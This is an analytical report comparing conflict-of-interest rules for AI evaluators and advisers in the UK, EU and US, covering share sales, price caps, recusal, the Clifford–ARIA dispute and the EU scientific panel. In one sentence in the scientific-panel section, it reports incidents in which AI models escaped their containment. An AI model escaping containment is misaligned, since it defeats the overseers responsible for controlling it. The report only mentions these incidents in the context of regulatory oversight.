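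The UK rule is stricter than US law in one respect, because a US official can waive an actual conflict and a British manager is supposed to remove it. But the British manager also decides whether the conflict is actual, and can keep the person on the test by calling it "perceived".

If the engineer who left a private lab eight months ago with $400,000 of its shares joined AISI instead of CAISI, she would have to declare both the shares and the old job before getting an offer. Her manager would almost certainly have to treat the shares as an actual conflict in a test of that lab's next model, and the department could instruct her to sell them. After a sale, no fixed period would bar her from testing the lab's models, so one manager might let her start in her first week and another might make her wait a year. Her manager would also have to decide, without the worked examples that US ethics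 officers have, whether she could test a competitor's model while she still owned the shares.

Managers know what the work involves, which is a decent reason to leave this decision to them. A manager could let the engineer suggest attacks on her old lab's safeguards but have someone else grade the results. However, the manager also needs the test done, may have few other people who can do it, and may have worked at the same lab. The guidance says only that an independent decision-maker may be necessary in some instances.

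Nigel Boardman, a lawyer who reviewed government standards in 2021, recommended a firmer rule that would bar new civil servants from dealing with or promoting their former employer for a period after they join, according to the National Audit Office's *Conflicts of Interest Good Practice Guide* (2024). The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethics, backed his recommendations that November. The government responded with new guidance in 2022. The current version tells staff to declare previous jobs, particularly in their early years in the civil service, but sets no period during which they are barred from dealing with or promoting a former employer.

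An employee who fails to declare a relevant interest can face disciplinary action. Criminal law comes in only for worse conduct, such as taking a bribe or trading on inside information. Even insider dealing law has limited reach here, since the offence concerns securities that trade on regulated markets. It fits an evaluator who sells Alphabet shares after seeing a bad test result much better than one who sells shares in an unlisted lab. (Separate UK government's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown servants* cover jobs after leaving, for one or two years depending on grade.)

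### What AISI staff have to make public

The public sees very little of this. A department must publish the relevant interests of its permanent secretary and of other senior civil servants on its board, as well as any paid outside work by senior civil servants. It does not have to publish shareholdings of staff below board level, so an AISI researcher could own a large stake in a lab, declare it properly and take no part in the relevant tests without readers of AISI's reports knowing.

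AISI does not appear to have published its own conflict-of-interest policy. Its senior staff who came from labs, such as Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung, have no public declarations of interests either. Outsiders therefore can't check whether they own shares in those labs, though the lack of a public declaration doesn't imply that they do or that they failed to declare them internally. By contrast, US officials senior enough to file the public disclosure form must list their assets in value bands.

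In August 2025, Jade Leung became the prime minister's AI adviser while remaining AISI's chief technology officer. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025) said that Leung would split the week between the two jobs and report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, but it did not mention any financial interests or safeguards. Leung has since moved from the technology post to become vice-chair, so different rules may now apply. If the Cabinet Office treats the vice-chair as an appointee, as its predecessor treated the chair, Leung would have to make a public declaration.

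### Rules for the chair and advisers

The Cabinet Office's *Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies June 2019* (2019) covers non-executive board members, who oversee a public body without running it day to day. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent department until July 2026, applied the code to its appointees. They must publicly declare any personal or close family interests that might conflict, or appear to conflict, with their duties.

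Appointees must withdraw from discussions and decisions in which they have a financial interest. They must also withdraw when a non-financial interest might suggest a danger of bias. The code does not require anyone to sell shares. Any such requirement comes from an individual agreement with the permanent secretary, so two appointees with similar holdings can have quite different terms.

| | AISI employees | AISI's chair and advisers | US federal employees |
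|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in a lab | Declare them; the department can order a sale | Declare them; any sale depends on an individual agreement | May keep them but not work on matters that affect them, apart from small listed holdings |
| Who decides | Usually the line manager | The permanent secretary | Congress set the bar; officials can grant waivers |
| What is public | Almost nothing below board level | A register of interests, sometimes with safeguards | Senior officials' holdings; waivers on request |
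| Penalty for working despite a conflict | Disciplinary action | Breach of the terms of appointment | Up to five years in prison |

The most detailed public evidence of how these agreements work comes from the registers for Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, and Matt Clifford, an investor who has held several government AI posts. The public versions date from February 2025. A few months earlier, someone made a freedom-of-information request about declarations by Clifford and another appointee, Saul Klein, both of whom held shares in the British AI company Faculty. DSIT's *Response* (2024) disclosed part of the information.

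### Hogarth's agreement

Hogarth agreed terms with DSIT's permanent secretary on becoming chair in June 2023, when AISI was still a taskforce. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* lists three principal requirements.

First, Hogarth could not hold investments directly related to AISI's work. The department identified four such investments, in Anthropic, Stability AI, Conjecture and Lakera. Hogarth sold the shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, as well as a stake in Faculty that the department had not considered in scope. Hogarth sold all of these at their June 2023 price, regardless of their value at the time of sale. Hogarth kept the stake in Stability AI, which makes image-generating models, but made arrangements not to gain from it personally. The register does not include details of how those arrangements work.

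Second, Hogarth had to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he held a financial interest. Third, he could not share non-public information from the role with outside interests.

Hogarth also remained a partner at Plural, which created a further problem because the venture capital firm can invest in AI companies. Under the agreement, he takes no part in Plural's decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within AISI's scope. The terms also cover direct economic interests in such companies, except for passive minority stakes held through a collective fund. That exception makes sense for a small investor in a fund that somebody else runs, but it is harder to apply to a partner in the firm. The published summary doesn't explain how the department treats Hogarth's share of Plural's profits.

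The summary has no term about model evaluations. Hogarth does not have to stay out of tests of Anthropic's models, presumably because the sale removed the financial reason for recusal. If an early backer still felt attached to a company, only the code's general rule about danger of bias would apply.

It is also unclear which terms apply now. The register shows Hogarth's appointment ending on 9 December 2025, but the AI Security Institute still listed Hogarth as chair in June 2026. The government must have extended the appointment, but the register does not show whether it also changed the agreement.

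### How a price cap works

An ordinary sale removes the conflict only once it happens, which can be months after appointment if the shares are in a private company and buyers are hard to find. In the meantime, the official may learn things that other investors don't know or influence decisions that raise the price. Fixing the sale price at the date of appointment stops the official from profiting from either.

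A hypothetical official owns 10,000 shares in a lab, worth £20 each, or £200,000 in total, when she becomes chair. The table shows what she would receive at different later share prices under an ordinary sale, a fixed price and a price cap.

| Market price when she sells | Ordinary sale | Price fixed at £20 | Price capped at £20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | £100,000 | £200,000 | £100,000 |
| £20 | £200,000 | £200,000 | £200,000 |
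| £50 | £500,000 | £200,000 | £200,000 |
| £80 | £800,000 | £200,000 | £200,000 |

Suppose the price has reached £50 and she hears in confidence that the lab's next model has done very well in tests. She expects the price to reach £80 once the news is out. In an ordinary sale, waiting would earn her another £300,000. Under either of the other methods, she gets £200,000 whenever she sells, so she can't profit from the secret or from softening a report to push the price up.

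The two methods differ if the price falls. Under a cap, she still loses money if bad news about the lab lowers the share price, so until she sells she has a reason to prefer a favourable report. A fixed price removes that reason too, but only if a buyer has committed to pay £20 even when the shares are worth £10. DSIT says Hogarth's price was calculated as at June 2023, which suggests it was fixed, but mentions no such commitment. The commitment probably never mattered for the Anthropic shares, because the company's value has grown so much.

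Neither method eliminates the gain. If she sells for £20 when the market price is £50, the buyer gets shares worth £500,000 for £200,000. That is fine if the buyer is a stranger, but a problem if the buyer is her business partner or someone who might return the favour later. A department that uses this method therefore needs to know who is buying. The public register does not name the buyers of Hogarth's shares.

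The US rules contain no such cap. A federal employee who sells to resolve a conflict gets the market price, and section 208 bars the employee from working on the matter until the sale. The British method suits a chair, who can't easily stay out of the institute's main work for months. Nothing published suggests that AISI has used it for technical staff.

### Clifford's agreement

Matt Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First, a firm that invests in start-ups, and was the prime minister's representative to the 2023 AI Safety Summit. He joined AISI's advisory board that November and became the prime minister's AI Opportunities Adviser in January 2025. The published terms apply to the adviser's post, which involved AI policy, not model testing. *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, published by DSIT, lists about 40 direct investments, plus holdings through a partnership and six private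 funds. None is in a leading frontier lab, but several are in AI companies, and one is in San Francisco Compute.

Hogarth had to sell investments, while Clifford mostly had to leave his alone. Clifford's agreement has 15 terms, several of which repeat the general code's rules on declaring interests and withdrawing from discussions. He also needed the permanent secretary's consent for any new outside job and had to accept that his declarations could become public under freedom-of-information law.

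The more specific terms apply to companies that do a significant part of their business in AI applications, model training, safety tools, digital skills or computing infrastructure. For those companies, during the appointment, Clifford agreed to:

- make no new investments
- take no part in decisions to invest or divest
- keep existing holdings at the same size unless the permanent secretary approved a change in writing
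- leave stakes in certain funds unchanged where they gave Clifford more than about £2,500 in any single company.

Clifford also had to stay out of all public procurement decisions.

When allowing a sale, the permanent secretary would also decide whether Clifford could keep any gain above the shares' value on the day before the appointment began. A cap on gains was mandatory only for the stake in Faculty, which Clifford had to make reasonable efforts to sell for no more than its price when the agreement was signed. If Faculty had no valuation from the previous 12 months, Clifford and the company would determine the price and discuss it with DSIT. If the stake had not been sold within six months, Clifford and DSIT would decide what to do next. Clifford had sold the whole stake by February 2025.

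A freeze is weaker than a forced sale. It stops an adviser from buying shares before a policy announcement or selling them before bad news, but the adviser still owns the shares, which may rise in value if the advice helps British AI companies grow. The cap applied only to sales during the appointment, so Clifford could keep any gain on shares sold after it ended. The general duty to withdraw from matters involving a financial interest gave some protection, but it would have been difficult to apply broadly, because an AI adviser who withdrew from everything that affected AI companies could not have done the job. Forcing Clifford to sell dozens of small private holdings instead may have seemed excessive, since the part of government involved does not regulate or test those companies.

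Other terms were meant to stop Entrepreneur First from profiting from what Clifford learned. During the appointment and for ten weeks afterwards, he could not take part in the firm's investment decisions or give it investment advice. He also could not advise portfolio companies within the agreement's scope, and the firm agreed not to invest in any such company that he had advised or coached since the appointment began. The permanent secretary could lift these limits early after confirming that Clifford had no commercially valuable confidential information about government policy in the relevant area. Clifford also promised not to pass on confidential information and, on leaving, to discuss with the permanent secretary how any inside knowledge might affect later investments.

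The ten-week period did not restrict taking a job at a lab. Based on the dates in the register, it would have ended by late March 2026, more than five months before Clifford's next job became public.

### The dispute over ARIA

That job was managing director of international affairs at Anthropic, dealing with governments outside North America. Clifford planned to keep another public post while doing it, as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA funds high-risk scientific research and does not evaluate AI models, but its chair's conflict is relevant to AISI because the same code for board members applies, and because the dispute showed how far a department would rely on recusal.

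Officials learned of Clifford's plan on 31 July 2026, according to the science minister's later account (McDonald, 2026). They assessed the conflict under the code and, in August, agreed safeguards with the interim permanent secretary of the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which had taken over responsibility for ARIA. Clifford would stay out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic, and information from ARIA was not to be used to the company's advantage.

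The appointment became public on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister. In the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" because much of the research that ARIA funds involves AI. She asked what assessment the government had carried out, how it would protect commercially valuable information, and whether any conflict could be too serious for recusal to manage.

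ARIA also held a commercial licence with Anthropic, as it did with other AI providers, according to a report by the news site Sifted cited in The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Anthropic told Sifted that Clifford was not involved in those dealings, which ARIA's executives handled separately with outside lawyers. Nobody has alleged that Clifford acted improperly.

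Both sides could cite the code. It requires members with a financial interest to withdraw from the relevant discussions, and the department had arranged for that. But it also requires members to ensure that no conflict could "reasonably be perceived to arise", and recusal does little about perception when the chair of a public research funder is also paid to represent an AI company to governments, including the UK's. The critics seem to have the better argument on perception. There is little evidence on whether the safeguards would have stopped Anthropic from getting an advantage, because they were in place for only a few weeks.

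Clifford decided on 6 September to resign and announced it the next day, explaining that the new job should not distract from ARIA's work. According to The Next Web, the Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced the decision. Jones (2026) reported in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* that Onwurah called it the right decision but warned that "important questions remain".

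Liam Byrne, chair of a second committee, the Business and Trade Committee, then put six questions to the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, in *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026). These included when Clifford had told Reynolds about the job, what criteria the department had used, whether it would publish its assessments, and whether it would review the rules on moves between senior policy posts and technology companies. Byrne complained that the department had not told the committee about the resignation directly, and asked for an answer by 11 September. No reply appears to be public.

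McDonald replied to Onwurah on 18 September that Clifford would stay as chair until 6 November, at the government's request, while the government looked for a successor. A longer list of safeguards would apply. Clifford now had to stay out of any decision that could shape the wider AI sector to Anthropic's disproportionate benefit, even indirectly. ARIA could not agree any partnership with the company during the transition. Clifford could not use the chair to support Anthropic's fundraising or public profile, and had to consider whether the company's public positions conflicted with the role. ARIA had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was applying the safeguards.

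If AISI's chair took a job at a frontier lab, safeguards like these would be much harder to apply. ARIA funds research in many fields, so its chair can avoid AI and still have work to do. AISI mainly tests models from a handful of competing companies, so a chair who withdrew from everything that might help one of them would miss most of that work.

McDonald's letter states who approved the arrangement and when, but does not describe the assessment. McDonald expressed confidence in the new safeguards and asked officials to look at ways to strengthen the department's process for managing conflicts. The letter does not directly answer Onwurah's question about whether a conflict could be too serious for recusal to resolve, or mention Clifford's seat on AISI's advisory board, which DSIT's register listed as ongoing in February 2025. It is unclear whether Clifford had given up that seat before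 joining a company whose models AISI tests.

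## What does the EU require of AI Office staff and its outside experts?

The EU has stricter rules on shares for AI Office staff than for the outside scientists who advise the office. An official may not keep a stake in a lab if it could impair her independence. The 60 members of the scientific panel face no such ban, but they must declare their larger holdings. The Commission can appoint outside experts to test a model, and they must meet the same basic condition of independence as the panel.

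### The duties of staff

The AI Office is part of the Commission, so its officials work under the Staff Regulations, the employment law for EU civil servants. The EUR-Lex version of the regulations, *Regulation No 31 (EEC), 11 (EAEC)* (1962), includes amendments up to January 2026. An internal investigation office handles breaches through inquiries and disciplinary proceedings, according to the European Commission's *Staff and ethics*. The regulations have no criminal offence like section 208.

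Article 11 requires officials to act only in the Union's interests and to take no instructions from outside. It also requires candidates to report any actual or potential conflict on a special form before they start. The Commission must examine the conflict and take it into account in a reasoned opinion. Officials need permission to accept outside payments, except for work they did before their appointment. A lab could therefore probably let an engineer's last shares vest after she joins the AI Office, since she earned them earlier, but she might then have to sell them.

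Article 11a bars officials from dealing with any matter in which a personal interest, especially a family or financial one, could impair their independence. An official assigned such a matter must report it immediately, and the Commission can reassign it.

Under Article 12b, officials need permission for outside work, paid or unpaid. The Commission can refuse only if the work would interfere with their duties or be incompatible with its interests, but the courts give it wide discretion. *The OFFICI@L Legal newsletter 107* (2025), from the Belgian law firm DALDEWOLF, describes an official on leave from the Commission's competition department who wanted to stay on as vice-president of an economic consultancy. The Commission refused, and the court agreed that even the appearance of a conflict was reason enough. The Commission would presumably also refuse to let an AI Office evaluator on leave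 consult for a lab.

Article 13 covers a spouse's job, so an evaluator whose husband works at Google DeepMind has to tell the Commission, even if he owns no Alphabet shares. If the Commission considers the two jobs incompatible and she can't promise that he will leave his within a set period, it decides whether she keeps her post or moves to another.

The AI Office has hired technical specialists as contract agents rather than permanent officials. They have the same duties as officials, because Articles 11 and 81 of the Conditions of Employment of Other Servants extend those duties to temporary and contract agents. DALDEWOLF's *OFFICI@L Legal Newsletter 106* (2025) points out that officials and other staff must also raise conflicts of interest without waiting for anyone to check.

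A separate 2008 Commission decision covers seconded national experts and sets similar duties of loyalty and independence. Their home employers, mostly national administrations, lend them to the Commission and keep paying them. A lab can't normally send an engineer to the AI Office this way, but a national AI agency could send a former lab employee.

### An official who owns shares in a lab

Under the third paragraph of Article 11a, an official may "neither keep nor acquire" an interest in a company that is under the Commission's authority, or has dealings with it, if the kind or size of the interest might impair the official's independence at work. This rule, which has no close American equivalent, now covers frontier labs that offer their models in the EU, because the AI Act puts the providers of general-purpose models under the Commission's supervision.

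On a literal reading, an AI Office official can't keep her shares by recusing herself from the tests they affect, as a CAISI evaluator can. But the rule covers only interests that threaten her independence in her own duties, so the Commission could presumably move her to a job in which the shares don't matter, though that would make little sense for someone it hired to test models.

The article sets no monetary threshold. According to DALDEWOLF, Commission guidelines from 2021 treat shares of any amount as a possible conflict, to be assessed case by case. Those guidelines concern the management of EU funds, so they are only a rough guide to how the Commission would treat an AI evaluator. An AI Office official with $12,000 of Alphabet stock would have to ask whether the holding is a conflict, whereas an American official could check it against a published limit.

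The courts have ruled that a conflict requires a real risk to independence, not a purely theoretical one, and that the Commission, not the official, decides whether a conflict exists. They have also ruled that a professional tie to someone doesn't automatically compromise an official's independence in a case involving that person.

The engineer with $400,000 of shares in her old lab would have to report the shares and the old job before the AI Office hired her. The Commission would almost certainly bar her from keeping the shares while testing frontier models. That could be a serious obstacle if she had no buyer, because Article 11a allows no waiver or extra time. Once she had sold them, she would face no fixed-term ban on testing her old lab's models, unlike at CAISI. The Commission could still keep her off those tests if it thought the old job might affect her judgement.

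Outsiders can't see how the Commission makes these decisions. The articles on conflicts don't require it to publish the interests of serving staff. The EMA, the EU's medicines regulator, has adopted a detailed decision on how it applies Articles 11 and 11a to the interests of its staff and job candidates. The AI Office does not appear to have published anything similar. (Article 16 covers jobs after leaving.)

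### The scientific panel

The AI Act also gives the AI Office a panel of outside scientists. Under *Article 68 Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the panel warns the Office about systemic risks, advises it on which models to classify as posing such risks, and helps develop ways to evaluate models. Its members must be able to show "independence from any provider" of AI systems or general-purpose models. They must also publicly declare their interests, and the Office must have procedures to "actively manage and prevent" conflicts.

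The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most members work at universities, and the rest work for public-sector organisations, independent research groups or civil society. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair.

The panel has already helped with enforcement. In the autumn, its members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which models had escaped their containment. At a meeting on 23 November, they began planning work on evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. A member with a stake in one of these companies could influence what the Office asks that company or its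 rivals, even without testing a model.

### From a ban on interests to a ban on contracts

Article 68 does not define independence, so the Commission had to define it in the regulation that set up the panel. The Commission narrowed its definition between the draft and the final version.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, quoted the draft rules in its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024). According to the submission, draft Article 10 barred experts from having "financial or other interests" in a provider, and draft Article 3 made "absence of conflict of interest" a condition of selection. Neither phrase is in the corresponding articles of the final version, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see EU Commission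 finalize panel of scientific experts*, listed conflicts of interest among the matters on which the Commission had made significant changes. The regulation's recitals, where EU lawmakers usually give their reasons, do not explain this change.

Final Article 10 bars experts from working for a provider, as an employee or under any other contract, during their term. Experts must declare anything else that could reasonably appear to compromise their independence, including the circumstances of close family members. If they don't, the AI Office can dismiss them. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) lists what to declare and includes the declaration form.

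| Tie to an AI provider | Draft, as ICCL quoted it | Final regulation | What the expert declares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current job or contract | Barred | Barred | Jobs and consultancies, paid or unpaid |
| Shares | Barred | No automatic bar | Holdings above €10,000 in one company, or with at least 5% of the votes |
| Past job | Not clearly covered | No automatic bar | Jobs in the past five years |
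| Research funding | Probably barred while it lasts | Barred only if it involves a contract with the expert | Support in the past five years to the expert or the expert's research organisation |
| Family member's job or shares | Not clearly covered | No automatic bar | Anything that could seem to undermine the expert's independence |

The €10,000 limit applies to each company separately. An expert with €9,000 of shares in each of four AI companies would not have to list any of them under that question, though a final question covers anything else that could seem to undermine independence. The form has no column for the value of a holding, so a reader who sees a lab listed can't tell whether the shares are worth €11,000 or €11 million. The form also doesn't explain how to value shares in a private company, which are the kind that former employees of several of the labs would hold.

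Experts must disclose past employment, but they do not have to wait after leaving a job before applying to the panel. The ban on jobs and contracts starts when someone applies, so a researcher could leave a lab one day and apply the next.

### How far does the ban on contracts go?

The ban on contracts is hard to interpret. The regulation's version includes the words "which could affect their independence", which may limit the ban to contracts that pose that risk. The call for applicants omits those words. Without them, the ban would cover an expert who pays for a chatbot subscription, which the Commission can't have intended.

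Former employees are a harder case. They often remain bound by a confidentiality agreement with the lab, and private shares usually come with an agreement between the company and the shareholder. If those agreements count, the ban on contracts would exclude many of the same people as the draft's ban on financial interests would have. The Commission probably does not read the ban that way. At least two panel members used to work at OpenAI. Miles Brundage left in 2024 and Jacob Hilton in 2023, so both jobs fall within the form's five-year period. Having worked there does not show that either still owns OpenAI shares or favours the company, and the Commission presumably wanted their inside experience.

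The ban also applies to the expert personally, and the regulation doesn't mention the expert's employer. Another member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested unreleased models for OpenAI and Anthropic. Independent testers need agreements with labs to get that access. If an agreement is with the organisation, an expert who works there has no personal contract with the lab, but the organisation may still depend on the lab's goodwill. For someone who runs such an organisation, there is very little difference between a personal contract and an employer's contract.

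### What happens to a declared interest

The Commission told applicants in its guidance that a declared interest is not necessarily a conflict. Its officials review each form and, if they find a conflict, can reject the applicant or appoint them with restrictions. For example, the person may have to miss certain meetings, refrain from drafting certain opinions, or abstain from a vote. The panel's secretariat, which the AI Office runs jointly with the Commission's research centre, keeps watching for conflicts during the term, and the Commission has to consider them when it assigns work.

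The European Commission publishes the members' biographies and declarations in one PDF. This is much more than AISI or CAISI publishes about its technical staff. But the Commission told applicants that it would ask search engines not to show the declarations, so someone who searches for an expert's name and a lab's name may never find them.

The regulation also doesn't require the Commission to publish what it decided about an interest. A reader may learn that an expert owns shares in a lab but not whether the expert took part in an opinion about that lab. The British registers for Ian Hogarth and Matt Clifford are better because they set out both the interests and the safeguards.

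### Who can test a model for the Commission?

AI Office staff who evaluate a model under Article 92 of the AI Act remain subject to the Staff Regulations. The independent experts the Commission appoints may come from the panel or elsewhere, but all must meet the conditions in Article 68. A contractor who tests a model for the Commission must therefore be independent of every AI provider, not just the provider of that model.

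Article 10's more specific rules apply to panel members. An evaluator from outside the panel would be subject to the ban on contracts or have to make a public declaration only if another rule or their agreement with the Commission required it. Article 92 leaves the arrangements for selecting and involving outside experts to a separate implementing act. When the Commission hires a company through public procurement, the EU's budget rules let it reject a bidder whose other business conflicts with the work.

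The panel regulation has one provision about members who take on an evaluation. Before appointing a member, the Commission must consider whether the evaluation could affect the member's existing work for the panel. For example, a member who is advising on whether a model poses a systemic risk might find it awkward to change position after being paid to test the model. If the Commission sees a problem, it gives the panel task to someone else. This check protects the panel's advice from being influenced by the evaluation. It doesn't cover whether the member's shares or former job could affect the evaluation itself, which falls under the general condition of independence.

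That condition will be hard to apply to the organisations best able to do the work. A company that tests models for a living probably has agreements with labs and possibly earns income from them. If the Commission excludes every such company, it will have to rely more on its own staff and on academics with less practice. If it accepts them, a company whose model fails a test will have obvious grounds for complaint when the tester also works for a competitor.

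### Eliminate conflicts or manage them?

Before the Commission had finished the regulation, ICCL argued against managing conflicts of interest. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) quotes David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety regulator, as writing that a conflict of interest "cannot be managed. It must be eliminated". In its later comments on the draft, ICCL asked the Commission to make anyone who declared a conflict ineligible. It also saw a contradiction in the draft, because nobody would need to consider conflicts when assigning tasks if the Commission selected only people without them.

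ICCL warned that AI companies would successfully challenge the Commission's decisions if the panel was not objectively impartial. It cited a March 2024 judgment in which the drug company D&A Pharma won a case over the impartiality of experts who had advised the EMA. A court can annul a decision for lack of objective impartiality without finding that anyone was biased. In a staff case that DALDEWOLF describes, an acting agency director rejected a compensation claim from an employee he had earlier testified against. The court annulled the director's decision because the procedure left a legitimate doubt about his impartiality.

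This argument is strong for AI. A company facing a large fine under the AI Act can afford to have lawyers read all 60 declarations. The panel only advises, but so did the experts in the D&A Pharma case. A company could also argue that the regulation defines independence more loosely than Article 68 allows, and that having no contract with a rival does not make someone with a large holding in it independent of "any provider". No court appears to have decided that point.

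ICCL also worried about money that reaches experts indirectly. It argued that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academic research to influence regulators, which would make conflicts on the panel impossible to manage. But it also assured the Commission that excellent, impartial experts would not be hard to find, because European governments fund many of the best academics. These claims are hard to reconcile. ICCL's letter cites a US antitrust official's remark that truly neutral academic experts are becoming rare, and if that's right, a strict rule would leave the Commission with few people to choose from.

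The Commission's approach follows the wording of Article 68, which assumes that some conflicts will arise and need managing. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, defended this approach more fully in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025), written in a personal capacity. He argued that the best people in the field often have some contact with industry through grants, testing contracts or policy work, and that this need not be a problem if enough members have no such ties and the panel is impartial as a group.

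The panel's size protects against conflicts of interest better in votes than in its other work. A formal alert about a model needs a majority of the members, so one conflicted expert is unlikely to decide it. But the Commission can give a task to a rapporteur and two contributors, and the other 57 members, even if impartial, are a weak safeguard if they mostly read what those three have written. The Commission would need to review the ties of the people on each task. The regulation allows this, but outsiders can't check whether it happens.

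National quotas also limited the choice of experts. Hundreds of people applied, according to Zenner, but the regulation calls for at least one expert from each EU country, provided a suitable person applies, and no more than three from any country. A small country may have only one or two specialists in frontier models, and a strict conflict-of-interest rule could exclude all of them.

ICCL and the Commission may be arguing about different kinds of tie. ICCL has the better case on shares. An expert can sell listed shares quickly, and the Commission already expects its own staff to give up holdings that threaten their independence. Keeping the draft's ban on financial interests would have excluded only a few people, those who could not sell private shares, and it would have removed the easiest objection for a lab's lawyers to raise. The Commission has the better case on past employment, because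 nobody can undo a past job and excluding everyone who has worked at a lab would lose some of the people who best understand how these companies test their models.

### The industrial AI envoy

The Commission chose Jim Hagemann Snabe, chairman of the German engineering company Siemens, as its special envoy for industrial AI until March 2027. He advises on the use of AI in European industry and does not evaluate models, but the 2026 dispute over his appointment gave some indication of how the Commission handles a conflict of interest when it wants a particular person.

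The Commission announced on 4 June that Snabe would suspend his role on several boards during the appointment, including those of Google Cloud and the software company C3.ai. Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put "robust safeguards" in place* (2026) reported "specific safeguards" for his possible return to industry as well, but said the Commission's spokesperson gave no details. Centre-left members of the European Parliament questioned the choice, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (2026).

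Transparency International EU and three other groups then asked the Commission to revoke the appointment. In their complaint, they cited Snabe's position at Siemens and his board seats at Bloom Energy, which supplies power equipment to data centres, and at the investment fund Temasek (summarised in Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *TI EU and civil society groups call on Commission to revoke AI envoy appointment*). The groups argued that even the suspended roles could influence him.

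By September the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, had opened an inquiry (Zagacho Gonçalves, *Da administração da Siemens para Bruxelas*, 2026). The inquiry concerns whether the Commission followed the EU Staff Regulations and its own rules on special advisers (European Ombudsman, *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations*, 2026). The Ombudsman can criticise an appointment and recommend changes but cannot cancel it.

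The scientific panel's rules would probably have been stricter for Snabe than the envoy's arrangements were. Siemens sells AI systems, so Snabe, as its chairman, would have struggled to show that he was independent of every provider, and his suspended seat on Google Cloud's advisory board might still count as a contractual relationship. He would also have had to declare his interests publicly.

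## What does divesting cost a lab employee, and does it deter recruits?

In Washington, London and Brussels, a recruit who owns shares in a frontier lab may have to sell them before she can do her new job properly. Although lab shares have risen fast, selling them probably costs most recruits less than either the unvested equity they forfeit or the drop in pay. Early employees with large holdings are a likely exception.

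### What a departing employee owns

Labs pay their staff in several kinds of equity, including options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price the company sets when it grants them. Someone who leaves loses her unvested options and usually has a limited time, often 90 days, to use the vested ones. Buying the shares takes cash and can bring a tax bill before she has sold any.

A restricted stock unit is a promise to deliver a share once conditions are met. At a listed company, the only condition is usually that the employee works there for a set time. Private companies often add a second condition, that the company goes public or is sold. An employee who has met the first condition can therefore leave a private lab and receive the shares years later. Until then, the units are a financial interest in the lab, but an ethics officer who asks only about shares would miss them.

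Employees normally keep vested shares when they leave, subject to the company's limits on selling. Some shares may have no financial value, though. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock market listing, describes a class of employee stock that carries votes on a few matters but no economic rights. An evaluator who held only that class would have no stake in the share price.

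OpenAI used to pay staff in profit participation units, which gave them a share of the company's future profits. Under its exit paperwork, departing employees could lose vested units unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped those terms in May 2024, after the press reported them, and said it had never taken back anyone's vested units. It replaced the units with ordinary stock when it restructured in October 2025. This matters for conflict rules because an evaluator whose old employer can cancel or freeze her stake has a reason to stay on good terms with it, whatever happens to the stake's price.

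The date an employee leaves a lab can determine whether they have any equity in it to divest. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI, told Axios that staff must work there for six months before any equity vests. Coxon left after four months and got none, but still had equity in OpenAI, a previous employer. Coxon did not go into government, but someone with that history at CAISI would have a financial conflict over OpenAI and only a recent job to declare at Anthropic.

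The largest loss is often unvested equity, which employees forfeit because they leave the lab, not because of conflict rules. If a lab grants an engineer $4 million of stock that vests evenly over four years and she leaves after one, she loses $3 million at the original price. A rival lab hiring her would often replace that stock with a grant of its own. A government can't, and US law bars her old lab from supplementing her federal salary.

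### When can she sell?

A private lab's shareholder agreements usually require the company's consent to a sale or give the company the first right to buy. Most employees wait for a tender offer, a company-organised sale in which investors or the company itself buy shares from staff at a set price. The company decides when to hold one, who may take part and how much each person may sell. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares this way at a valuation of $500 billion. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was preparing one for some of its employees. A recruit who joined CAISI between tender offers could wait many months for a buyer, and section 208 would bar her from testing her old lab's models in the meantime.

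Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (McQue, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) put the company's value on debut at $1.5 trillion, which fits the opening price of $111.50 and the 13.4 billion shares outstanding in the prospectus (MarketWatch, *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO*, 2026). At the offering price of $83, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion. By 30 November the price was around $102 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO's Federal AI Proposal*, 2026), which values the company at nearly $1.4 trillion.

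Employees can't sell all their shares as soon as their company lists. Companies and their banks use lock-ups, agreements that bar insiders from selling for a time, to keep a surge of sales from pushing down the price. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. Only the first batch in the table was specifically for current and former staff, directors and consultants, and it excluded the founders.

| Date | Shares that may become available |
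|---|---|
| First day of trading | Up to 315 million |
| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million |
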